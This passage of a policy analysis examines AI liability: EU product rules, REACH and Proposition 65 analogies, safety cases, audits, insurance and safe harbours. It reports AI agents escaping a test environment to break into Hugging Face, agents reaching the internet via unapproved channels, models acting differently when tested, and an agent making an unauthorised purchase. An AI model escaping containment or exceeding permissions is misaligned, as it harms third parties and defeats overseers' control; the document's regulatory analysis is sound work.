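The new rules cover products placed on the market or put into service after 8 December 2026 (corrected in May from 9 December). The 1985 rules still apply to older products. This boundary will be hard to draw for AI because developers constantly change products already on sale. Under the recitals, software counts as a new product when an update or continuous learning substantially modifies it, for example by changing its purpose or making it riskier in a way the maker did not originally foresee. Replacing the model behind a chatbot might count, but fixing a few bugs would not.

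Many member states look likely to miss the 9 December deadline for passing the necessary laws. In late summer, Reed Smith found that Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania had finished. Twelve others had drafts, seven had taken first steps, and Greece, Luxembourg, Malta, Portugal and Spain had shown no public progress. According to Januschewsky, Germany's parliament passed its law on 8 October, but Austria's government had not yet sent a bill to parliament as of 4 December.

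The delays matter because a victim generally cannot enforce a directive directly against a private company. If Lena lived in a country that had not passed its law implementing the directive, the court would have to interpret existing law in line with the directive as far as the wording allowed, but it could not apply a presumption that contradicted that law. She might be able to sue the state for its delay, but that would be a separate and harder lawsuit.

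### The directive that the Commission withdrew

In September 2022 the European Commission proposed the new product liability rules together with an AI Liability Directive. The second proposal covered negligence claims under national law and would have helped people and companies whose losses the product rules leave out, wherever that law allowed compensation.

The disclosure rule in the proposed AI Liability Directive covered high-risk AI systems. If a company refused a request for evidence from someone with a plausible claim, that person could ask a court to order disclosure, even before suing for damages. If the company disobeyed such an order during a lawsuit, the court would presume the breach of duty of care that the evidence was meant to prove.

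The proposal also contained a presumption about causation. Suppose a credit-scoring company trains its model on muddled records, and the model gives a self-employed baker a terrible score. Her bank refuses a loan and she loses the lease on her shop. She can show that the score cost her the loan, but not that the muddled records caused the score. The court would have presumed that link if she met three conditions:

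1. She proved that the company was at fault, or the court presumed it because the company withheld evidence. For a high-risk system, the fault had to be a breach of certain AI Act duties, such as those on data quality.
2. It was reasonably likely that the fault had influenced the model's output.
3. She proved that the output caused her loss.

The company could rebut the presumption. For a high-risk system, it could also avoid the presumption by showing that the baker could reasonably get the evidence and expertise to prove the link herself. For other systems, the presumption applied only if the court thought proving the link would be excessively difficult.

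The Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal because it expected no agreement on it. Stanciuc describes the withdrawal as part of a drive to simplify EU law and make Europe more competitive. Some lawmakers and industry groups had argued that the AI Act and the new product rules were enough. Axel Voss, the centre-right member steering the proposal through the European Parliament, called the withdrawal a strategic mistake.

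The argument resumed after AI agents broke into outside companies' systems in 2026. In an October debate reported by Stanciuc, the Socialist Alex Agius Saliba urged the Commission to bring the directive back, and the Green member Kim van Sparrentak called for a liability law that would also cover testing and development. Arba Kokalari, of the centre-right, replied that the AI Act already gives Europe a full rulebook. But that Act mostly lets regulators fine companies, and the fines do not compensate the people harmed.

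Reviving the old text would help her only partly. She would still have to prove that the company was at fault, unless the company withheld evidence, and the old text would not have required countries to compensate purely financial losses if their laws did not already do so. It would have done more for claimants who suspect a company of carelessness and need its records to decide whether to sue. Without it, they depend on national rules that differ across 27 countries. EU law already shifts the burden of proof in many discrimination cases once the facts suggest discrimination, so the gap is largest for financial losses and for harm to businesses.

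### Evidence on the likely effects

No court has decided an AI case under the new rules, which do not yet apply. According to Wolf Theiss' *EU Product Liability Directive Tracker 2026* (2026), courts will probably take some time to clarify how they work. For now, the best evidence comes from cases under the 1985 directive.

A 2018 evaluation for the Commission found that about half of unsuccessful product liability claims failed because the victim could not prove the defect or its link to the damage. This suggests that the new presumptions address a real obstacle, but some of the products may not have been defective, so the finding does not show how many of those victims deserved to win.

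*W and Others v Sanofi Pasteur*, decided by the Court of Justice in 2017, concerned a Frenchman who developed multiple sclerosis soon after a hepatitis B vaccination. Medical research neither established nor ruled out a link. His family pointed to the timing, their lack of any history of the disease, and many reported cases of the same kind. The court held that national judges could find a defect and causation from such circumstances if the evidence was serious, specific and consistent. But it barred national rules that treat causation as proved whenever certain facts are present, because such rules would in effect shift the burden of proof to the manufacturer.

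The ruling shows that judges could already help victims who lacked scientific proof, so the new rules may change less in France than in countries whose courts rarely draw such inferences. Judges who are free to draw them can still rule against the claimant, as France's highest civil court did four months later when it dismissed the family's case. Critics feared that judges would mistake coincidence for cause, and the same danger exists with AI. If someone becomes depressed a month after starting to talk to a chatbot every day, the timing may look persuasive in court, although many people become depressed for other reasons and some turn to a chatbot because they already feel unwell.

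Academic assessments of the 2022 proposals were mostly cautious. Philipp Hacker called them a half-hearted approach that relied on disclosure and narrow presumptions. Mindy Nunez Duffourc and Sara Gerke, who study medical law, warned that some patients harmed by opaque medical AI might be unable to win a claim against either the manufacturer or the doctor. The final directive requires less proof from those patients when their case is excessively difficult to prove. But it does little to settle how accurate a medical model has to be, and it does not cover carelessness by a doctor who relies on one.

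Member states will have to publish final appeal judgments in cases under the directive, and the Commission will collect them in a public database. Researchers can then see how often a refusal to disclose evidence decides an appeal. They will learn much less about companies that settle as soon as a court orders disclosure, although such settlements may be the most common effect of the new rules.

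## What happened when chemical firms had to prove safety

Chemical companies have faced shifted burdens of proof for decades, while courts have barely begun to apply them to AI. The EU's REACH regulation keeps a chemical off the market until its maker files safety data. California's Proposition 65 requires a warning unless the company can show that exposure is low enough. Both laws go further than a presumption in a lawsuit because they apply before anyone has been hurt.

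### No data, no market

REACH took effect in 2007. A company that makes or imports at least a tonne of a chemical a year must register it with the European Chemicals Agency (ECHA). The registration dossier describes the chemical's hazards and uses, and larger quantities require more data. According to the German risk assessment institute BfR, a company may sell a chemical in the EU only after registering it and supplying the information needed for safe use.

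American law long assumed the opposite. According to *Environmental exposures and cancer*, the Toxic Substances Control Act of 1976 treated every chemical already on sale as safe, and Congress did not update it until 2016. Wagner criticised this system for rewarding ignorance.

By the end of 2018, companies had fully registered 16,500 substances under REACH in 66,000 dossiers, according to ECHA's *REACH Evaluation Joint Action Plan*. But many of the dossiers were incomplete. An early German study, BMUV's *REACH Compliance*, evaluated 1,814 dossiers for chemicals made or imported in the largest quantities, at least 1,000 tonnes a year, and found deficiencies in 58 percent.

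Oertel, Menz and colleagues (2020), in *REACH Compliance*, examined dossiers for chemicals in the range of 100 to 1,000 tonnes. They screened 2,053 dossiers, then picked 500 at random and looked more closely at eight subjects, such as harm to reproduction and to wildlife. On average, 45 percent of the entries met the requirements, 24 percent did not, and the other 31 percent could not be judged without a deeper analysis. Forty-six percent of the dossiers fell short on harm to wildlife, so the share that fell short on at least one subject is probably higher.

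Fewer than an eighth of the entries relied on an accepted standard test of the chemical itself. More than half gave a reason for not testing or offered substitute evidence. The most common substitute was "read-across", inferring a chemical's effects from tests of a similar one. Companies had a legitimate reason to do this, because REACH encourages them to avoid animal testing. But ECHA complains that these arguments very often lack solid scientific justification.

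The German researchers checked most of the substitutes for form rather than scientific quality, so some entries they passed may also be weak. A chemical with a deficient dossier may still be safe, but nobody has shown that it is in the way the law requires.

The results of ECHA's own checks look worse. In 2016 it made 183 checks and issued 168 requests for missing information (Citeline's *ECHA Report*). In 2017 it asked for more data in 151 of 222 cases (Food Packaging Forum). ECHA mostly checks chemicals it already has some reason to worry about, so the German random sample is a better guide to dossiers in general.

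So many poor dossiers got through because ECHA issues a registration number once a dossier is complete, without judging the quality of the data. In practice, the company can then start selling without having proved that its chemical is safe, and the authorities have to find the gaps.

### How the EU enforced the rule

REACH originally required ECHA to check only 5 percent of dossiers. In 2019 ECHA and the European Commission planned to raise this to 20 percent, and by the end of 2024 ECHA had checked 23 percent of all registrations (JD Supra's *ECHA Updates Annual Evaluation Statistics and Recommendations to Registrants on Improving Dossiers*).

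Most companies supply missing data when ECHA orders them to. CHEManager's *ECHA publishes REACh Evaluation Report 2014* describes 282 follow-ups, in which 72 percent of companies had complied. ECHA issued 44 statements of non-compliance that year, and in 30 cases the data arrived after national authorities stepped in. But ECHA has no power to take a chemical off the market after a failed check, according to an agency statement reproduced by Chemycal. Only national authorities can act against the company, which loses little by delaying because it can usually keep selling while officials draft the order and laboratories run the tests.

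The Commission planned a revision of REACH that would have let authorities revoke the registrations of companies that persistently ignored orders (H2 Compliance's *EU REACH Revision*). Its internal review board rejected a first draft in September 2025, and the Commission abandoned the revision in April 2026 (National Law Review's *Commission Officially Sets Aside Plans for a Full Revision of REACH* (2026)). Some importers ignore the registration duty altogether. Inspectors in 29 countries recently found that one in three substances in imported mixtures lacked the required registration (Council of the European Union's *REACH Regulation* (2026)).

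### A warning unless exposure is low

Under Proposition 65, which California's voters approved in 1986, the state keeps a list of chemicals that cause cancer, birth defects or other reproductive harm. The list had 879 entries as of August 2026, according to *Establishing Proposition 65 Safe Harbor Levels for Estragole and Methyleugenol in Cosmetics*. A business with at least ten employees must warn people before knowingly exposing them to a listed chemical, unless it can show that the exposure is below a safe level. For a carcinogen, the limit is one extra case of cancer per 100,000 people exposed over a lifetime. The state publishes safe levels for many chemicals, so a company often only has to measure its product and compare the result with the published level.

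This splits the burden of proof sensibly. The state has to show that a chemical is hazardous, because that takes research no single shopkeeper could do, while the company has to show how much of it reaches people, because it is best placed to find out.

Companies can also avoid the warning by removing the chemical. *Conducting evaluations of evidence that are transparent* repeats examples from the state's website, including the removal of a solvent from most correction fluids and toluene from most nail polishes. These are the state's own success stories, and other rules and customers' worries may have contributed to these changes. Better evidence comes from *How a Right-to-Know Law Shifts Industry away from Chemicals of Concern* (2025), which reports interviews with managers at about 30 large manufacturers and retailers. More than three-quarters said the law had prompted them to reformulate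 products. Silent Spring Institute's *California's Proposition 65* presents the interviews as showing a shift towards safer products. The interviews show that large companies pay attention to the list, but managers who agree to an interview may not be typical, and nobody measured how many products changed.

Knox, Schwarzman and colleagues (2024), in *Trends in NHANES Biomonitored Exposures in California and the United States*, looked for an effect of California's chemical listings in people's bodies. They used blood and urine samples from a national health survey to track 37 chemicals, of which California had listed 26 and the other 11 were closely related to listed ones. Eleven of the listed chemicals were added during the survey years, so the researchers could compare levels before and after listing, in California and elsewhere.

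Levels generally fell nationwide, whether or not a chemical was on California's list. The median level of bisphenol A, used in plastics, fell by 15 percent after California listed it. Over the same period, the level of bisphenol S, a closely related chemical that was not listed, rose by 20 percent. Manufacturers had probably replaced bisphenol A with bisphenol S.

The nationwide fall is hard to interpret. If companies reformulate for every state at once, Americans outside California benefit too, and comparing them with Californians will hide the law's effect. But other pressures could also have lowered levels everywhere, even if the law had no effect. Chemical Processing reports a 77 percent drop in PFOS, a long-lasting industrial chemical, but its main American maker began phasing it out in 2000, 17 years before California listed it. *Toxic Avenger or Label Overlord*, from ACSH, a group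 that often criticises chemical regulation, reports declines in 14 of 22 listed chemicals and calls the results mixed.

Silent Spring Institute's *People's exposure to toxic chemicals declined in the U.S.* discloses that payments from Proposition 65 lawsuits partly funded the study. The researchers want governments to test people before and after a new chemicals law takes effect. Such testing would have answered the question much better.

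### Too many warnings and too many lawsuits

California's Proposition 65 penalises companies for omitting a required warning but not for adding an unnecessary one. A company that is unsure about its product can print a label for almost nothing, while a test costs money and might show that the product is harmful. Californians therefore see warnings in car parks, hotels and restaurants, and have little way of telling whether a warning reflects a serious danger or only legal caution.

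The warnings may not teach people much either. *Awareness of Alcohol and Cancer Risk and the California Proposition 65* compares surveys from before and after a 2018 update to the state's alcohol signs. About 42 percent of Californians knew that alcohol is linked to cancer, compared with 34 percent of other Americans, but the study found no evidence that the update had widened the gap. Most of the law's benefit probably comes from companies that change a product to avoid the label.

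Private citizens and groups can sue companies that fail to warn. They keep a quarter of any civil penalty and can recover their lawyers' fees, which made up roughly three-quarters of settlement money in the late 2010s. Critics argue that some law firms look for easy targets and settle for slightly less than a defence would cost. Supporters answer that the state could never inspect so many products itself. Both can be right, since a lawsuit brought only for the fee may still make a product safer, for example by getting lead removed from a toy.

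Putting the burden of proof on sellers can lead to the wrong result, as it probably did for coffee in California. Roasting coffee beans creates acrylamide, a listed carcinogen. In 2018 a Los Angeles judge ruled that Starbucks and other sellers had failed to prove that the amount in coffee was acceptable, so they would have to warn customers. A year later the state exempted coffee, because the research as a whole did not suggest that drinking it posed a significant risk of cancer.

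### Who loses when nobody knows the odds

Releasing a product is worthwhile only if its benefit exceeds the probability of harm multiplied by the size of the harm. With benefit B, probability p and harm H, the condition is:

B > p × H

If nobody can state p, nobody can show whether the condition holds, so whoever has the burden of proof loses. The product goes on sale if critics have to prove danger, but not if the company has to prove safety.

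An AI model that would bring $1 billion of benefits but could cause a $200 billion disaster is worth releasing if the chance of disaster is below 0.5 percent. Nobody knows the true chance, so the table shows what each default would cost if it were well below or well above 0.5 percent.

| True chance of disaster | Expected harm from release | Cost of wrongly blocking it | Cost of wrongly releasing it |
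|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 percent | $0.2 billion | $0.8 billion | None, since release is right |
| 2 percent | $4 billion | None, since blocking is right | $3 billion |

If these are the only two possibilities, blocking is the better default when the model has more than about a 21 percent chance of being the dangerous kind. So a legislature that chooses a default still has to guess the odds, but it does so once for a whole class of products instead of leaving a court or an agency to guess each time.

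The default also determines who pays for research, since a company that can't sell without evidence has a reason to produce it. Blocking a safe product does less damage if the block lasts only until the evidence arrives, while some harms from unsafe products are permanent. This favours making the company prove safety when the possible harm is very large and tests could settle the matter fairly soon. When the possible harm is small or no test could help, requiring proof mostly keeps useful products off the market. The damage from a mistaken restriction also depends on how strict it is, and a needless warning on coffee did far less than a ban would have.

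### Stable chemicals and changing models

A large share of REACH dossiers were deficient, even though chemical firms had several advantages in proving safety. A chemical's basic properties do not change from year to year, laboratories have agreed methods for testing whether it damages genes or kills fish, and every company that sells it can share the results.

An AI model is harder to test than a chemical. Its developer may update it every few weeks, and customers connect it to new tools and use it for purposes that nobody tested. It may also behave differently when it detects a test. Developers would be tempted to use their own form of read-across, arguing that a new model resembles an older one that passed. The EU's code of practice already excuses some models from outside evaluation for this reason. The argument is reasonable after a minor update, but a new model may have abilities that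 its predecessor lacked. Oertel and colleagues found that 17 percent of the read-across arguments they assessed for chemicals clearly failed, usually for lack of a proper justification or an adequate study.

AI is easier to regulate than chemicals in one respect. ECHA had 66,000 dossiers, but an agency that covered only frontier developers might receive a few dozen a year and could read each one before the model's release. However, if a law lists particular dangerous abilities, developers may end up with models whose unlisted abilities are just as dangerous, much as manufacturers replaced bisphenol A with similar chemicals.

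### Proving a negative before release

A 2026 proposal would require frontier developers to meet a binding public safety standard before releasing a model. An independent auditor would check each model, and a regulator could block any that failed. Developers would also have to report incidents after release. The rules would first cover the ten to twelve largest developers, roughly those spending at least $10 billion a year on AI research and development. Each would have to present a safety case, a structured argument with evidence that the risk is below a set limit. Unlike the audits Illinois has enacted, this would put the burden of proof on the developer, because an unconvincing safety case would keep the model off the market.

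One objection to requiring proof of safety is that a model can pass any number of tests and still cause a disaster on the next request. If the law demanded proof that this could never happen, no model would qualify.

The usual reply is that regulators of aircraft and medicines ask for good evidence that the risk is below an acceptable level, not for such proof. If a model passes n independent trials without a failure, we can be 95 percent confident that its failure rate is below about 3/n. To show a rate below 1 in 10,000, the developer would need about 30,000 trials without a failure. Testing on this scale is often hopeless in toxicology, as Wagner's example of a chemical test that would take millions of rodents shows, but a computer can run 30,000 conversations in a day.

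This reply works for harms that occur at a fairly steady rate in ordinary use, such as dangerous medical advice, but not for an attacker who keeps searching for the one phrasing that gets past the safeguards, because the trials are not a random sample of what that attacker will try. A developer can sometimes avoid this problem by showing that the model lacks a dangerous ability, for example that it cannot do the early steps of making a weapon even after experts have fine-tuned it to try. But this kind of evidence will become rarer as models grow more capable, and developers will have to rely on safeguards, which are much harder to prove effective.

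The proposal leaves open which harms, at what probability, should block a release, and how to set standards for abilities that nobody can yet measure. Its supporters answer that aviation, medicine and nuclear power also lacked a mature science of safety when governments first regulated them, and that the rules pushed companies to develop one. REACH partly supports this, since companies produced a great deal of data, but also thousands of weak excuses for not testing. An AI regulator would have to judge the quality of the evidence before release and be able to withdraw approval afterwards, neither of which ECHA can do.

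Even a strict rule on release would not have prevented the break-in at Hugging Face, which happened during an internal test. Developers also have to run a model to gather evidence for its safety case, so they cannot prove it is safe beforehand. Drug regulators handle this problem by approving clinical trials separately from sales. A similar rule for AI would require developers to show that a test environment is secure before putting a dangerous model in it.

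## How the three tools help and hinder one another

A developer that had to prove its test environment was secure would produce records that an auditor, an insurer and a court could all use. This overlap is a good reason to combine audits, insurance and shifted burdens of proof. But the tools can also work against one another, because the same record that lowers a developer's insurance premium may cause it to lose a lawsuit.

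### What each tool gives the others

Audits help insurers set premiums, but how much they help depends on what the auditor writes. An insurer can base a premium much more easily on a finding that agents escaped from a test environment in three of 50 attempts than on a finding that a developer "substantially complied" with its own framework. The insurer also needs the full text. Under the US House of Representatives' FRONTIER Act, the public would get only a redacted version of a verifier's report and could not use freedom-of-information requests to see the rest. An insurer would therefore have to demand the unredacted report as a condition of cover.

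Insurers, in turn, can pay auditors, and they lose money if the auditors are wrong. Weil's main example is Underwriters Laboratories (UL) in its early years, when fire insurers funded it. If UL approved a dangerous electrical fitting, those insurers paid for the damage.

UL's later history supports Weil only in part. Manufacturers took over the cost of testing, and in 2012 UL turned its testing business into a for-profit company, which went public in 2024. People still trust the mark, so insurers' money may matter more for starting an honest tester than for keeping it honest. But UL has made serious mistakes since manufacturers began paying. In 1980 the new owner of Federal Pacific Electric disclosed that the company had used deception to get UL approval for most of its circuit breakers. A laboratory that insurers paid might have missed the fraud too. Fire insurers would at least have seen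 any bad approvals in their claims, because buildings burn every day, but insurers of AI catastrophes would have no such feedback.

Weil also credits insurers with the inspection systems that made boilers safer, but he warns that an insurer bearing the risk will be a good verifier only if cover is compulsory, the customer keeps part of the loss, and the insurer has enough capital to pay.

Presumptions make liability a real risk, which gives insurance something to cover. In the earlier example, a penalty for silence raised the expected cost of a claim from 10 for every developer to 15 for a careful one and 80 for a careless one. An insurer would have no reason to tell the two apart without the penalty, because it would charge both the same. With the penalty, mistaking a careless developer for a careful one could cost the insurer 65 per claim, which would justify a good deal of inspection.

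A presumption of carelessness does not help the victim when the developer was careful. *The Stick, the Carrot, and the Net* (Haykel, 2025) describes how OpenAI's agent Operator spent $31.43 of a reporter's money on eggs without permission, although OpenAI had built safeguards to prevent unauthorised purchases. If a court found those safeguards reasonable, a negligence claim would fail and a liability insurer would owe nothing. Only strict liability or a no-fault compensation scheme would cover such losses.

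Audits also help developers rebut presumptions. A developer that must show its safeguards were reasonable can point to an outside audit done before the accident, which is more convincing than tests it ran after the lawsuit began.

Incident reports help auditors decide where to look, insurers estimate how often things go wrong, and victims find out that something happened. Trout says that laws on reporting data breaches led cyber insurers and their customers to focus more on preventing harm, because they could hide less of it. According to Cooley, the frontier AI laws of California, New York and Illinois require developers to report critical safety incidents. Illinois sets a deadline of 72 hours, or 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury.

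The FRONTIER Act has similar deadlines, but its reports would be confidential. Federal officials would see them, and so could state attorneys general who asked. Congress would get only anonymous totals once a year. Insurers can't set a particular developer's premium from industry totals, and victims can't use them at all. It would be more useful to publish the type, cause and cost of each incident after a delay, without details that could help an attacker.

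### Audit reports as evidence

The clearer an audit report is, the more it helps an insurer, but also anyone suing the developer. Suppose an auditor writes that staff twice saw agents reach the internet in May and that nobody blocked their access. If an accident follows in July, that sentence would be strong evidence of negligence. A developer that chooses its own auditor may therefore prefer one who would write only that network controls could be stronger.

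A developer can also route the work through lawyers. In American law, attorney-client privilege protects confidential communications made to get legal advice, and a related rule protects most material a party prepares because it expects a lawsuit. Neither rule protects the underlying facts, so a claimant can still demand the agents' logs and question the engineers. But the claimant may not get the analysis that explains what thousands of pages of logs mean.

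Courts do not always let a company withhold an investigation report that its law firm commissioned. In 2019 a hacker stole data on about 100 million Americans from the bank Capital One, and the bank's law firm hired the security company Mandiant to investigate. Mandiant already had a contract with the bank for much the same work, and the bank shared the report with regulators, its accountants and about 50 employees. In 2020 a federal court ordered the bank to give the report to the customers who were suing it, because the bank would have needed a similar report even without a lawsuit.

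By that reasoning, a developer would struggle to claim privilege over an audit that a statute requires. Privilege is more likely to affect the work around the audit. Lawyers could run a rehearsal audit first, keep its findings to themselves and advise engineers to give the official auditor short answers. The engineers would then learn less about their own system, as has sometimes happened after cyberattacks. Insurers would also learn less, because a company can lose privilege over a report by showing it to an outsider.

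The law could reduce this conflict without hiding the evidence. When the US National Transportation Safety Board investigates a plane crash, it publishes its conclusions, but nobody may use the Board's report in a lawsuit for damages. Claimants can still use the flight data and the wreckage. A similar rule for compulsory AI audits would exclude the auditor's opinion but leave the logs, test results and emails available. The main drawback is that victims would have to pay their own experts to reach the same opinion.

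Another approach is to reward disclosure. Since 1995 the US Environmental Protection Agency has waived much of the fine when a company finds a violation through its own audit, reports it promptly and corrects it. The policy gives companies no benefit for keeping violations secret, and victims can still bring claims. This seems the better model for faults that a developer finds before they hurt anyone.

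### When an insurer prefers silence

A penalty for silence gives the careful developer in the example a reason to open its records. The developer's insurer normally wants this too, because the insurer pays the damages. But the records might reveal a weakness that other developers share. If disclosure saves the insurer 65 in this case but leads to claims costing 20 against each of four other customers, the insurer loses 15 overall and will advise silence. A mutual insurer that covered the whole industry would face this choice most often.

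Liability policies also commonly forbid customers to admit fault without the insurer's consent, so a developer that is open about its mistakes may risk its cover. A compulsory insurance law could void any policy term that penalizes a developer for disclosures that a statute or a court requires.

### How much protection a certificate buys

Some governments protect developers in court if they pass an audit, an arrangement called a safe harbour. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2025) describes a March 2025 version of the bill that gave developers civil immunity for harm caused by a certified AI model. By May, according to the California Senate Committee on Appropriations' *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2025), legislators had reduced this to a rebuttable presumption that the developer had taken reasonable care.

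The protection later disappeared from the bill. The July summary in the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2026) lists none. It also records that AI safety groups supported the bill and technology trade associations opposed it. Weil wrote in July that the bill had failed, but the legislature passed it in August and the governor signed it on 9 September. The final text, in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), sets up a voluntary scheme for designating IVOs.

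| Law or bill | Who gets protection | What they get | Main limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 813, March 2025 draft | Certified developers | Immunity from civil claims | None of the limits in the Connecticut pilot appears in the committee's summary |
| SB 813, May 2025 draft | Certified developers | A presumption of reasonable care | The claimant can rebut it |
| SB 813 as signed | Audited developers | The audit is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" a claim | The audit must follow a standard identified under the law |
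| Connecticut pilot | Verified developers | They can use the verification as evidence in private suits over injury or property damage | Only for harms the verification covers, and not against the state |
| FRONTIER Act (bill) | Licensed IVOs | Immunity from claims over catastrophes | Wilful misconduct that causes death or serious injury |

California's final wording is unusual because it refers to whether an audit took place, not whether the result was good. A claimant could presumably use a bad result against the developer. The state has until January 2028 to publish its criteria for IVOs, so developers may have to wait some time before this provision helps them.

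The Connecticut General Assembly's *Public Act No. 26-100* (2026) is more detailed. A developer loses the benefit if it acted recklessly, misled the IVO or failed to make a correction the IVO required. The state can also drop an IVO if a model it verified causes the kind of harm verification was supposed to prevent and the IVO's methods were to blame. However, each IVO proposes its own definition of acceptable risk, so IVOs could compete for customers by offering weaker definitions unless officials reject them.

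The pilot runs from October 2027 to March 2031, but the state's evaluation is due by the end of 2028. By then evaluators should know which companies joined. They will probably know little about how courts treat the certificates, because lawsuits take longer.

The FRONTIER Act protects the verifier (the IVO) instead of the developer. Zweifel-Keegan reported in *A view from DC* that the draft released before the bill already contained such a shield. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) does not mention the shield, but explains that generally applicable state laws would survive, so developers would remain open to ordinary lawsuits. Some protection for IVOs is reasonable, since few organisations would verify a frontier model if one mistake could bankrupt them. But the bill goes too far. Someone who lost only property could not sue the IVO at all, and an injured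 person could not demand its documents until the court had ruled on any motion to dismiss, even though those documents might be the only evidence of misconduct. Requiring IVOs to carry insurance up to a fixed limit would protect them while still making their mistakes expensive.

### The case for safe harbours, and what it leaves out

Dean Ball gives one of the better arguments for safe harbours in Hyperdimensional's *How Should AI Liability Work? (Part II)*. He writes that even if legislatures do nothing, judges can extend liability to AI as they once did to other products, so developers cannot know what they will owe. With a safe harbour, they would know what to do. Under one version he considers, a startup that had found a better way to prevent harm could ignore the approved practices and rely on its insurance. Haykel adds that immunity could encourage openness, because a company that can't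 lose a lawsuit has less reason to hide its records. A voluntary scheme also needs to offer companies some benefit, or only those that are already careful will join.

Weil objects that a liability shield changes what developers try to do, because it rewards only the precautions that qualify them for the shield. Liability rewards any precaution that prevents harm cheaply.

In an invented example, a developer's systems cause $40 million of harm a year, and the developer pays for half of it because some victims cannot prove their cases. A filter costs $5 million a year, prevents $8 million of harm and earns a certificate. Better isolation of test environments also costs $5 million and prevents $20 million of harm, but does not count towards the certificate.

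| Effect of the certificate | Cheapest choice for the developer | Developer's yearly cost | Remaining harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Isolation only | $15 million | $20 million |
| Cuts expected damages by a third | Both precautions | $14 million | $12 million |
| Full immunity | Filter only | $5 million | $32 million |
| Full immunity, but victims recover only a tenth of their losses | Neither | $4 million | $40 million |

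Full immunity leads the developer to drop isolation, the precaution that prevented the most harm. A certificate that cuts expected damages by between a sixth and a half leads the developer to adopt both precautions. If victims were always fully compensated, the developer would adopt both without a certificate. If victims are rarely compensated, even full immunity is worth less than $5 million to the developer, so nobody joins.

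A good IVO would require the isolation as well, but no IVO can list precautions against dangers it has not noticed. Weil's objection is therefore strongest for new technologies. Ball replies, in effect, that little deterrence would be lost for the worst dangers, because managers tend to ignore catastrophic liability anyway. That is a reason to add safety standards, but not to exempt developers from liability as well. California's signed law and Connecticut's pilot avoid the worst result in the table, though the legal protection they offer may be too weak to attract many developers.

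### The tools applied to the Hugging Face break-in

Before OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July 2026, some OpenAI staff had seen agents use an unapproved channel and reach the internet. A yearly compliance audit could easily have missed these signs because they were only weeks old. An auditor working permanently inside the company, with access to incident records, might have connected them, but this is a guess, since OpenAI's own managers had not.

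An insurer could have refused cover until outsiders had tried to break out of the test environment. This condition would be cheap and easy to check, but it is also uncertain whether any insurer would have thought of it beforehand. A presumption against developers with missing records would probably have changed little, because OpenAI kept detailed records but failed to act on them.

A 72-hour reporting deadline would not have made OpenAI disclose its role in the attack sooner, because the company told Hugging Face within about two days of its internal alert. Reports of the earlier incidents might have helped more. The US House bill would create a reporting system open to the public as well as to developers, so one office could have received OpenAI's account of escaping agents and then Hugging Face's account of an unknown intruder. But OpenAI would first have had to recognise the earlier events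 as reportable, and an official would have had to connect the two accounts. An insurer might have delayed OpenAI's disclosure if its lawyers had wanted to approve it first.

The answers are firmer for the period after the attack. METR had agreed not to judge OpenAI's safeguards. Under the FRONTIER Act, the government could have ordered an IVO to judge them, with access to staff and unredacted records. Insurance would have added little, because OpenAI could presumably pay Hugging Face's losses itself. If OpenAI withheld records, a presumption could help someone suing the company to prove carelessness. It would not be needed to prove who carried out the attack, because OpenAI has already disclosed that.

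A certificate might have protected OpenAI, depending on the law. The first draft of SB 813 could have blocked a private lawsuit, at least if the certificate covered models still in testing. The signed version does not distinguish private claims from public ones, so OpenAI could probably cite an audit even in a case like California's. Connecticut's law would keep the certificate out of a case brought by a state.

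### Which tool to adopt first

Schwarcz and Wolff, who doubt that insurers will make AI safer, want governments to make AI companies report risks and incidents. The argument for starting with reporting is that regulators, insurers and courts all need the information, and a reporting rule is easy to correct if it works badly. American states have mostly begun this way. But a company facing small fines and little liability can comply by filing vague reports.

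Starting with liability would give insurers something to cover, as happened with workers' compensation, Trout's model. The European Union is taking this route with its new product liability rules, which do not require insurance. Until cover is available, though, a victim may win in court against a company that can't pay.

Starting with insurance would put money in place before a disaster. American insurers formed pools for nuclear power before any commercial reactor had melted down. After the terrorist attacks of September 2001, by contrast, insurers withdrew cover so quickly that major construction projects stalled, because banks would not lend without it. Trout fears that an AI disaster could have a similar effect. But an insurance mandate would achieve little without real liability, and insurers do not yet offer enough cover to meet a large mandate.

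Reporting and record-keeping duties are the easiest first step to defend, partly because a court can fairly penalise a developer for missing records only if the developer already had a duty to keep them. Stronger liability could follow soon after. The same law could make insurance compulsory from a date a few years ahead, which would give developers time to form a mutual insurer and insurers time to study the incident reports.
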